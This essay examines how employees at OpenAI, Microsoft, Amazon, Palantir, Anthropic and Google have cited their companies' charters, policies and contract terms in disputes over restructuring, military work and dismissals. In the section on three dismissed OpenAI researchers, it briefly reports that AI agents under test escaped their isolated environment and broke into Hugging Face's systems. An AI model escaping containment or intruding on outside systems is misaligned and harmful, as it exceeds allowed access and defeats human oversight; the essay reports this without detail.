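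Markov had direct knowledge of what Altman told the staff, but his inference from one lie that the Charter was a sham is much weaker. His declaration is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief, because the restructuring had little to take away if the Charter had never been a real check. Both claims can be true if the board had the legal power to check management but management never let it use that power effectively. In that case, a court that preserved the old structure would have saved only an opportunity to restrain OpenAI.

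OpenAI responded that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", that the mission would stay the same, and that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", had the same structure. Markov did work at Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The signers had objected that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, so the rest of the response missed their point.

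Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she had to decide whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. She wrote that it made claims about the facts and did not help the court with the legal questions. She had earlier accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode, at a stage of the case when the public interest was directly relevant.

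Her refusal shows how hard it is for employees to use what they know in somebody else's lawsuit. Employees can testify if a party calls them as witnesses, but they can't volunteer evidence by putting it in a brief. The refusal was not a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the Charter.

### Taking the argument to the attorneys general

On 23 April, less than two weeks after filing the brief, five of its signers joined four other former employees and more than 20 outside experts in publishing a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among them. This time they relied mainly on the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argues as follows:

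1. The articles give the nonprofit's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, as opposed to "the private gain of any person".
2. Control of a leading AI company serves that purpose better than any amount of money would.
3. Directors who gave up control would therefore be acting against the purpose, and beyond their legal powers.
4. The attorneys general can stop them on the public's behalf.

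The signers used the Charter as supporting evidence, quoting it to show that OpenAI itself had treated building AGI as secondary to the mission. The stop-and-assist clause is the plainest example. It was sensible to give the Charter less weight than the articles of incorporation, because OpenAI can edit the Charter on its own website, while California's attorney general is responsible for making charities comply with their articles.

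The second step is the most open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that a nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars would do more good than one with a veto it rarely used. The signers responded by citing what Altman told the US Senate in 2023, that the nonprofit fully controlled the business and that its principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors". They asked the attorneys general to find out why safeguards he had praised in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

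A different coalition, of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, had petitioned California on 9 April, mainly to make sure OpenAI's nonprofit received a fair price. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and defended its commitment to its founding principles. Once a regulator was involved, OpenAI had to argue its case in detail to someone who could reject it.

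On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

The campaigners welcomed the decision but warned that "control" could mean very little. In their May follow-up, they explained that the directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its stated purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, even if a nonprofit elected them. Only significant shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the purpose, and there was no reported case of any doing so in the decade since Delaware created this type of company. The campaigners therefore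 asked the attorneys general to make sure the new company's certificate of incorporation included a primary duty to the mission and the Charter.

### What the restructuring kept

The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised restructuring. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and compared the result with both the old structure and the original plan:

| Safeguard | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
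|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the for-profit company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | Not guaranteed | In safety and security decisions only |
| The Charter | Ahead of profit, under the operating agreement | No commitment | Kept, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
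| AGI, once built | For the nonprofit to govern | No such right | No such right |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly to go | Gone |

As the first section explained, California's memorandum clearly requires OpenAI only to publish the Charter. Delaware's conditions go further and include the company "using the principles" of the Charter to carry out the mission. Delaware's wording would therefore give an attorney general more support for holding OpenAI to the stop-and-assist clause.

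Delaware law also provides someone to represent humanity, which the Charter seemed not to do. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the department notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". But this authority covers the nonprofit, not the company it controls, so its usefulness depends on the powers the nonprofit still has.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds the most important remaining power, which is to halt the release of a model. In safety and security decisions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This matters more because OpenAI has removed safety from the wording of the mission, as Gioino (2026) reported. The attorneys general also gained regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and notice of major changes, which 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview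 with the campaigner Tyler Whitmer, calls "additional hooks".

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too sweeping even then, since the board had tried to do so in 2023. Further evidence against his claim came in 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but incomplete. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff to supervise the company.

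The stop-and-assist clause remains mainly a written commitment. Almost a year after the restructuring, the campaigners were still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stood by the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

### The Musk verdict

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned his $38 million in donations into a business worth $800 billion and abandoned the charity's mission. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

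The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lead lawyer called the result "substantive" and not technical, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

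Even if Musk had won, employees might have learned little about the Charter. His direct donations stopped in 2017, and he left the board in February 2018, two months before OpenAI published the Charter. His claim concerned what the founders had promised a donor, while the employees who relied on the Charter had joined because of that later, different text. The trial did help these employees in one practical way, because Kolter gave his account of the delayed models in his testimony.

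### Charter, charity or attorneys general?

The attorneys general were the immediate reason the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI needed their consent, and it had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, so the attorneys general could pressure the company simply by taking their time. The former employees had no comparable leverage, and the only court they approached declined to read their evidence.

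But the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI was a charity. If it had been an ordinary company with the same Charter on its website, its directors could have changed its structure without asking either of them. Charitable status was also not enough without a public official willing to use it. In 2023 it gave the board the legal right to dismiss Altman but did not prevent his return, and in 2026 it did not help a donor who sued too late.

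The Charter probably made the smallest difference to the main result. The mission was also in the articles of incorporation, and Delaware began its review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees wrote to anyone in government. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorney general had focused from the outset on keeping the mission first and the nonprofit in control. These were also the former employees' main requests, so their letters did not set her agenda, though they may have strengthened her resolve or improved her arguments.

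The Charter did affect the details of the settlement. Both states mentioned it in their terms, although the original plan had left it out. Without the Charter, the campaigners could still have argued that the nonprofit should stay in control, but they could not have named a specific promise that shareholders would have reason to break. OpenAI could have quietly abandoned the Charter, but former employees helped make it a document that a regulator expects to see.

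### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems, and no attorney general intervened. The company made the deal just as Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed. The contract combined any-lawful-use terms, which let a government customer use a model for any legal purpose, with some stated limits.

Some employees objected publicly. Altman soon conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and within days the company renegotiated the contract to more explicitly rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, still resigned in March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

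The only Charter language these critics could cite was the promise to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Mass surveillance could well be such a use, but a supporter of the contract could reply that arming a democracy prevents worse concentrations of power elsewhere, and the Charter doesn't settle the disagreement. The renegotiated terms were closer to an explicit prohibition, and OpenAI put them in a contract with its customer, not in the Charter. Users and outside critics were complaining at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to employees.

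The restructuring terms might have helped if the contract counted as a safety and security matter, because the directors would then have had to ignore the revenue. By September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counted as a safety and security matter, and Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract.

### Three dismissed researchers

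In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their dismissals are a safety problem because colleagues who no longer know what they may say to outside experts will stop raising concerns.

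Much of the background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which AI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow the models' reasoning.

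The letter does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so the accusations appear only in the researchers' denials. They deny leaking information to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni believe they stayed within their mandates when dealing with outsiders, and Balesni adds that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that after IT failed to remove this access, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

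The dismissals look harsh if all of this is true. But the account comes from three people defending their reputations, and parts of it depend on what OpenAI's rules were while, as they acknowledge, the company was still developing them.

These three use the mission to defend their own conduct, which they say was "in line with OpenAI's mission", whereas earlier dissenters had used it to criticise a decision about the company. This is a weak defence against dismissal, because a manager can accept that an employee meant to serve the mission and still conclude that the employee broke a confidentiality rule.

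They never cite the Charter, although its promise to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" describes the work they were defending. They rely instead on Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. This was probably the better choice, because the promise was only a month old, it concerned the organisations they were worried about, and anyone could check whether OpenAI had let the evaluators in.

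They also chose their readers well. The Safety and Security Committee answers to the nonprofit, an arrangement the attorneys general had insisted on keeping. It oversees safety practices, not personnel, which helps explain why the letter says so much about the effect of the dismissals on safety work and does not ask for the researchers to be reinstated. The three end the letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees posted in November 2023 when they wanted Altman to return.

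In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to assess its work from inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. Their letter may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out, although Altman had made his promise before they wrote it.

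It is debatable whether OpenAI has kept the promise in full, because an evaluator with an agreed scope may have much less freedom than an employee. The announced terms also cover what the evaluators may examine and publish. In addition, the researchers had asked for clear rules on what employees may share with outside safety organisations. Judging from their letter, this was the issue behind at least two of the three dismissals.

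## Appeals to company values at Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Anthropic

Google employees mostly quoted the AI Principles, and OpenAI's staff quoted its mission and Charter. Staff at Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Anthropic have appealed to a wider range of texts, including a human rights policy, environmental targets and the terms customers accept when they buy a service. Microsoft is the most useful for comparison because its employees have quoted several of these texts to largely the same executives.

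| Dispute | Text employees cited | Whom the text commits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, JEDI, 2018 | Mission statement and AI principles | Microsoft, in general terms | Microsoft bid anyway |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | Mission statement | Microsoft, in general terms | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024 to 2025 | Human rights statement; management relied on its terms of service | Microsoft; its customers | Two reviews, then a partial cut in services |
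| Amazon, AI letter, 2025 | Net-zero pledge | Amazon, by 2040 | Amazon restated the pledge |
| Palantir, letter from former staff, 2025 | Code of conduct | Palantir and its staff | Palantir kept its government work |
| Microsoft, AI letter, 2026 | Environmental pledges | Microsoft, by 2030 | Too recent to judge |

### Microsoft's military contracts

In October 2018, days after Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, an anonymous group of Microsoft employees published a letter urging their company not to bid. They did not say how many they were, but the blogging site Medium confirmed that they worked at Microsoft, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. Quoting the company's mission statement, they wrote that they had joined in the hope of "empowering every person on the planet to achieve more", not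 to end lives.

They also accused executives of betraying Microsoft's AI principles, which call for AI that is fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent and accountable. The accusation was weak because the principles describe qualities of a system, and a weapon could have most of them. The employees seem to have recognised this. Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* quotes them asking what the principles meant for "the violent application of powerful A.I. technology", and Nextgov's *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI* (2018) reports that they wanted principles modelled on Google's.

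Their letter appeared hours after the deadline for bids, and Microsoft had already submitted one. Two weeks later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, answered at a staff meeting. In his written version, *Technology and the US military* (2018), Smith promised the US military "the best technology that we create" and argued that a company that left the market would have less say in how armies use AI. He offered to help employees who objected move to another team. He did not mention the AI principles. Microsoft won the JEDI contract a year later, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021.

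In February 2019, another group of employees wrote a letter objecting to a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, for soldiers. The army wanted the headset to "increase lethality". Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reported that more than 50 employees were behind the letter at first. *Microsoft CEO Defends Army Contract for Augmented Reality* reported that the organisers later claimed more than 200 signatures. Microsoft had around 130,000 employees.

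The signers again appealed to the mission of empowering "every person and organization on the planet". In the full letter, printed in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, they argued that a mission to help people do more implied helping them "do good", and that "every person" included Microsoft's own staff. But their argument added to the mission's wording, and a literal reading suited management better because an army is also an organisation.

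The employees had a better answer to Smith's offer of a transfer. They argued that engineers can't ask to leave a military project if they don't know they are working on one. Engineers had worked on HoloLens before the army contract existed, thinking that it would help architects and surgeons.

Nadella replied that Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". He was appealing to a competing value, which Schimmelfennig describes as one way to escape this kind of argument. Microsoft's mission statement was too broad for the signers to show that their own value took priority. Microsoft kept the contract, and in 2021 the army expanded it to up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

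The signers had also asked for a public acceptable use policy that ruled out weapons, and for an independent board with the power to enforce it. They considered the company's existing ethics review, AETHER, too opaque for that role. Six years later, Microsoft cut off a military customer because of its restrictions on how customers may use its products.

### The campaign over Israel's use of Azure

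No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that Microsoft workers started in 2024, calls on the company to end its Azure cloud contracts with the Israeli military and government. In their petition, *Microsoft*, the campaigners demand an independent audit of whether Microsoft's ties to Israel comply with the company's Global Human Rights Statement. They also cite Microsoft's withdrawal from South Africa in 1986 as a precedent.

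Employees used the same statement inside the company. After AP reported in February 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's AI, more than a dozen employees used a forum for reaching senior leaders to ask whether the company was violating its stated principles, according to Fortune (2025). One employee quoted Microsoft's commitment to reduce "the risk of harm" and asked whether it had "completely abandoned" its human rights statements. The Guardian's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel’s war on Gaza* reports that the post had disappeared by the next morning.

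Microsoft gave its first detailed answer in May 2025, a few hours after the campaign sent a letter signed by 1,515 employees (eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* gives the count). Microsoft (2025) said it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find more facts, in response to concerns from employees and the public. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft concluded that it had kept its human rights commitments.

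This was a formal review, and Google employees are not known to have obtained one by quoting the AI Principles. But Hossam Nasr, a campaign organiser whom Microsoft had dismissed, told eWeek that the company never engaged with the group during the review. Microsoft also conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what happened in the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies supplied, so its finding of no evidence meant rather little.

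On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use. Protesters occupied Smith's office later that month. Microsoft fired two employees who took part, accusing them of serious breaches of its "code of conduct", according to TechCentral.

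On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The American Friends Service Committee's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* calls the cutoff the first known case of a technology company ending services to the Israeli military mid-contract over human rights.

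The campaign had asked for far more. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other services, and the digital rights group Access Now complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended. The ministry apparently planned to move the recordings to a competitor's cloud.

### Did terms that bind customers give staff more standing?

Microsoft's terms of service had an effect that its mission statement and AI principles had not, partly because they allowed management to give way without admitting fault. A breach of the terms is the customer's wrongdoing, while executives would be to blame if Microsoft broke its own human rights statement. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a memo to staff, Smith (2025) wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country". He could present the decision as enforcing a rule that applied to every customer, and avoid taking a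 position on the war.

The terms also prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft acted on this fairly specific rule rather than on a much broader one in its AI code of conduct for customers. The broader rule prohibited using Microsoft's AI "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", which, read literally, would exclude much of what armies do.

But the terms of service already applied to the ministry in May, when Microsoft found no breach. By August, Microsoft had what it called "additional and precise allegations". Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not access because it had promised not to look at customers' content. That promise made it hard to apply rules about what customers do, so employees needed someone outside Microsoft to leak the facts.

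In 2026, workers accused Microsoft of supporting mass surveillance by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A spokesperson told PC Gamer that the company's terms do not allow the mass surveillance of civilians and that "we do not believe ICE is engaged in such activity". The same prohibition applied in the Israeli case, but this time Microsoft disputed the facts, and the workers had no evidence comparable to the Guardian's to make it investigate.

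The terms are also hard to separate from Microsoft's values, because Smith based the rule on the company's "longstanding protection of privacy as a fundamental right". Press coverage, a boycott campaign and the protests were all pressuring management at the same time. The terms probably gave staff more standing than the values did, but only once there was proof of a breach. Even then, employees could not enforce the terms, because they are a contract between Microsoft and its customer.

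Microsoft created a way for employees to start an inquiry, which it describes in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Any employee who believes that developing or deploying a technology violates company policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, through the "Trusted Technology Review" section of Microsoft's complaints website. A Microsoft team follows up and refers the matter to others where appropriate. The company also promised better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts.

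This partly meets the 2019 complaint that workers could not see or use the ethics review. However, Microsoft staff run it, and the summary includes no deadline for a decision and no commitment to tell the employee the outcome. The HoloLens signers had wanted outsiders with the power to enforce the policy.

### Environmental targets at Amazon and Microsoft

A climate pledge is easier to check than most value statements because it has a number and a date. Amazon promised in 2019 to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. It announced the pledge the day before a planned employee walkout over climate change, so the workers who now cite the pledge may have helped bring it about.

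In late 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind that walkout, published its *AI Open Letter* to chief executive Andy Jassy and his senior team about the company's rapid adoption of AI. More than 1,000 employees and 4,000 outside supporters have signed it. The signers accuse Amazon of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". They write that its annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019, and that it plans to spend $150 billion on data centres, some of which will keep coal plants running. They want clean energy for data centres, a say for ordinary employees in how Amazon uses AI, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

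Amazon replied that it remained committed to the 2040 goal and that progress would not always be linear. In 2025 the deadline was still 15 years away, so management could accept every figure in the letter and still deny having broken the pledge. The signers could show that Amazon was heading in the wrong direction, but they would have needed interim targets to prove a breach.

The signers had less to cite on jobs. They quoted Jassy's prediction that AI would make work "even more exciting and fun" and contrasted it with shorter deadlines, higher expected output and his forecast that Amazon would need fewer people. The prediction did not commit Amazon to anything, although quoting it invites Jassy to explain himself. The signers also noted that Amazon had scaled back its diversity commitments, which left them with less published language to hold the company to.

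No Tech For Apartheid, a joint campaign by Amazon and Google workers, opposes Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with the two companies. The campaign quotes Amazon's promise to "embed respect for human rights throughout our business". This promise has the same weakness as Microsoft's mission statement, because it doesn't name any customer or use that Amazon must refuse. Amazon has kept the contract despite the campaign.

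Microsoft's environmental deadlines are closer than Amazon's. In November 2026, current and former employees circulated an open letter, signed "concerned Microsoft workers", asking the company to recommit to being carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030. Kanchwala reports in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* that the demands come under three headings: no AI without worker input and protections, no AI without protections for communities, and no trading environmental promises for AI. With 2030 about three years away, it is much harder for Microsoft than for Amazon to answer that progress is uneven.

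Most of the letter is about work inside Microsoft. The signers object to pressure to use AI tools in almost every task, often with little training, and want the company to stop rewarding or reprimanding employees based on their use of AI. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reports that they addressed their colleagues as well as management and criticised a "speed-at-all-costs" policy. The letter drew more attention when Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people. The signers may not need to cite Microsoft's published values for these complaints, since US labour law protects joint action over working conditions much better than objections to a customer.

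### Palantir's code of conduct

Palantir makes data analysis software for armies, intelligence services and immigration agencies. In May 2025, 13 former employees published a letter condemning its work for the Trump administration. They titled the letter "The Scouring of the Shire", after a chapter of *The Lord of the Rings*, the source of Palantir's name.

The signers cited Palantir's code of conduct, which is an unusual choice. Google's code is mostly about how staff should behave, but Palantir's also makes commitments about the effects of its software, such as protecting vulnerable people and developing AI responsibly. The signers argued that Palantir's leaders had abandoned these principles.

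Palantir had recently taken a contract worth about $30 million to build software that helps ICE track and deport migrants. The signers could argue that the migrants were the vulnerable people Palantir had promised to protect in its code. A defender of the contract could answer that ICE also arrests people who prey on the vulnerable. The code has no rule for deciding which of these should count for more, and Palantir continued the work. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had argued as early as 2019 that elected governments, not technology companies, should make such decisions. Nadella's answer to the HoloLens letter was similar.

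The signers had already left Palantir, so they could speak without risking their jobs. But they could not threaten to resign, and the company had no obligation to review a complaint from former employees.

### Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches

Anthropic gives its staff something more useful than a right to complain. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test its models and what safeguards it will apply as they become more capable. In the version of October 2024, Anthropic also committed itself to a procedure for suspected breaches:

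1. An employee can report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy.
2. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, it can go to members of the board instead.
3. Anthropic tracks and investigates the report, and protects the person who made it from retaliation.
4. If the investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic takes corrective action in proportion and documents it. The officer keeps the board informed of substantial cases.

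Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. In 2024, former OpenAI employees objected to OpenAI's use of such agreements.

This policy entitles an employee who cites it to a formal investigation. Citing it works best for precise duties. For example, if the policy requires a test before a certain date, an employee can check whether anyone ran it.

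The channel covers only breaches of one policy, so an employee who dislikes a customer or thinks Anthropic is moving too fast has nothing to report unless the policy forbids it. Anthropic can also change the policy, as it did in February 2026, when it moved away from some of its firmest commitments. The channel can't help an employee who objects to the new wording.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

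The same month, Anthropic was defending different limits in its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use and gave the company a deadline of 27 February.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Shortly before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Afterward, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge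 in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

In this dispute, Anthropic's management was following the company's published text, so staff had no need to quote it against them. The limits were specific prohibitions and, like Microsoft's terms of service, applied to a customer. But Microsoft had chosen when to enforce its terms, and the Israeli ministry could take its data elsewhere. Anthropic's customer was its own government, which could retaliate.

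Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses and warning that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies also supported Anthropic's lawsuit in an amicus brief. One was Google's Jeff Dean, a long-standing opponent of autonomous weapons. The employees argued that while no law governs these uses, the limits AI developers write into their contracts are an important safeguard.

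The signers of the open letter cited a competitor's limits as an example, which made sense because Google had deleted its weapons pledge a year earlier and the OpenAI Charter does not name either use. The example also showed that a company could refuse. But a competitor's contract does not bind the signers' own managers, who can answer that they have negotiated different protections. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and Google later made one too.

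### The resignations at Anthropic

Two researchers publicly resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and neither appears to have based his case on a company text. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, left on 9 February. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported that he cited conflicts over values. In his letter he wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. But he did not identify a commitment that Anthropic had broken, so managers could agree with the whole letter without having to change anything in particular. Much of it was about wider dangers, which he called "a whole series of interconnected crises" (quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril’*, 2026).

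Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he left over the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automatically make themselves more capable. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But he said that Anthropic was far more responsible than OpenAI, where he had worked before, and was not currently cutting corners on safety (eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

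The reporting channel could not have addressed his concern, because he was not alleging a breach of policy. Anthropic could follow its policy fully and still take part in the race that worried him.

Coxon still got a public answer from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Few employees who quoted a value statement have drawn such a frank admission from a senior colleague. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, which made it hard to accuse him of acting for money.

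## Discipline, labour law and contract claims

Jacob Coxon criticised Anthropic as he left, when it could no longer dismiss him, but most employees who quote their company's values want to keep their jobs. A US employee dismissed for quoting those values needs an exception to at-will employment to challenge the dismissal, and an objection based on a value statement may not fit any exception.

### Google's speech rules and dismissals

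In August 2019, a year after the first Dragonfly letter, Google issued guidelines that discouraged employees from debating politics at work. The company told them that their primary responsibility was "to do the work we've each been hired to do" (Morris, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*, 2019). Google was also creating a team of moderators and building a tool for flagging internal posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019).

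The guidelines still left employees "free to raise concerns and respectfully question and debate the company's activities", but Google expected them to have good information and to avoid misleading statements that could undermine trust in its products. Employees petitioning that month against work for the US border agencies could hardly have good information, because Google would not say whether it had bid for the contract.

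Employees who look for better information may break a different rule. Bergen and Eidelson (2019) reported in *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* that Google dismissed four software engineers on 25 November 2019. Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman, Paul Duke and Laurence Berland had all been active in protests at the company, and the first three had circulated a petition against working with the border agency CBP. Google accused the four of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, according to WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*. They denied accessing and leaking confidential documents. In December, Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, after she wrote a browser notification that reminded colleagues of their right to organise.

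The protests against Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract, led to many more dismissals. On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud division. Police arrested nine people for trespassing, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, according to NBC Miami's *Google terminates 28 employees after multicity protests*. By the end of the month, the protesters alleged that Google had fired about 50 workers or placed them on leave (Associated Press' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*).

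Quartz reported that Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, wrote to staff that the protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property" and physically got in the way of colleagues' work. Sundar Pichai then sent a memo praising Google's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" but telling employees that "this is a business" and not a place to disrupt colleagues or "use the company as a personal platform", according to Axios' *Google's idyllic campus image shattered by protester firings* (2024). By heading this passage "Mission first", Pichai invoked Google's mission against protesters who had been quoting its values to managers for six years.

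Google justified the dismissals by citing its code of conduct and other internal policies, HR Dive reported. The protesters could have cited the same code in response, because in it Google tells employees "don't be silent" if the company falls short. But the code's precise rules mostly govern staff conduct, so in a disciplinary case the company can usually cite a specific rule against an employee, who has only the general instruction to "speak up".

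Google can fairly say that it did not dismiss the thousands of people who signed the Maven letter, and that most employers would discipline someone for occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause. This defence would not justify punishing anyone who stayed out of the sit-ins. The protesters' complaint to the labour board, quoted in National Review, alleged that Google had also punished people for "perceived participation".

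### Was "Don't be evil" a contract?

In November 2021, Rivers, Waldman and Duke sued Google for damages in a California court. They argued roughly as follows:

1. When Google hired them, they signed conduct rules that included "Don't be evil".
2. Google can dismiss employees who break those rules, so the rules are part of the employment contract.
3. By organising against work for the border agency, they were following the motto.
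4. Google therefore broke the contract when it dismissed them for it.

Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, told NPR that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms, and that a motto employees can lose their jobs for violating "must have meaning". She was right that a vague term can be binding, since courts often decide whether somebody acted in good faith or made reasonable efforts. The harder question is whether Google had promised anything. Telling employees not to be evil does not obviously commit the company to behaving well itself, or to keeping employees who think it has behaved badly.

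California courts will enforce an implied contract if the evidence shows that both sides intended one. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the California Supreme Court let a dismissed executive try to prove that his employer had implicitly promised to dismiss him only for good cause. Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Bolsters At-Will Employment* lists four factors the court considered relevant: the employer's personnel policies, the employee's length of service, any assurances of continued employment, and the practice of the industry.

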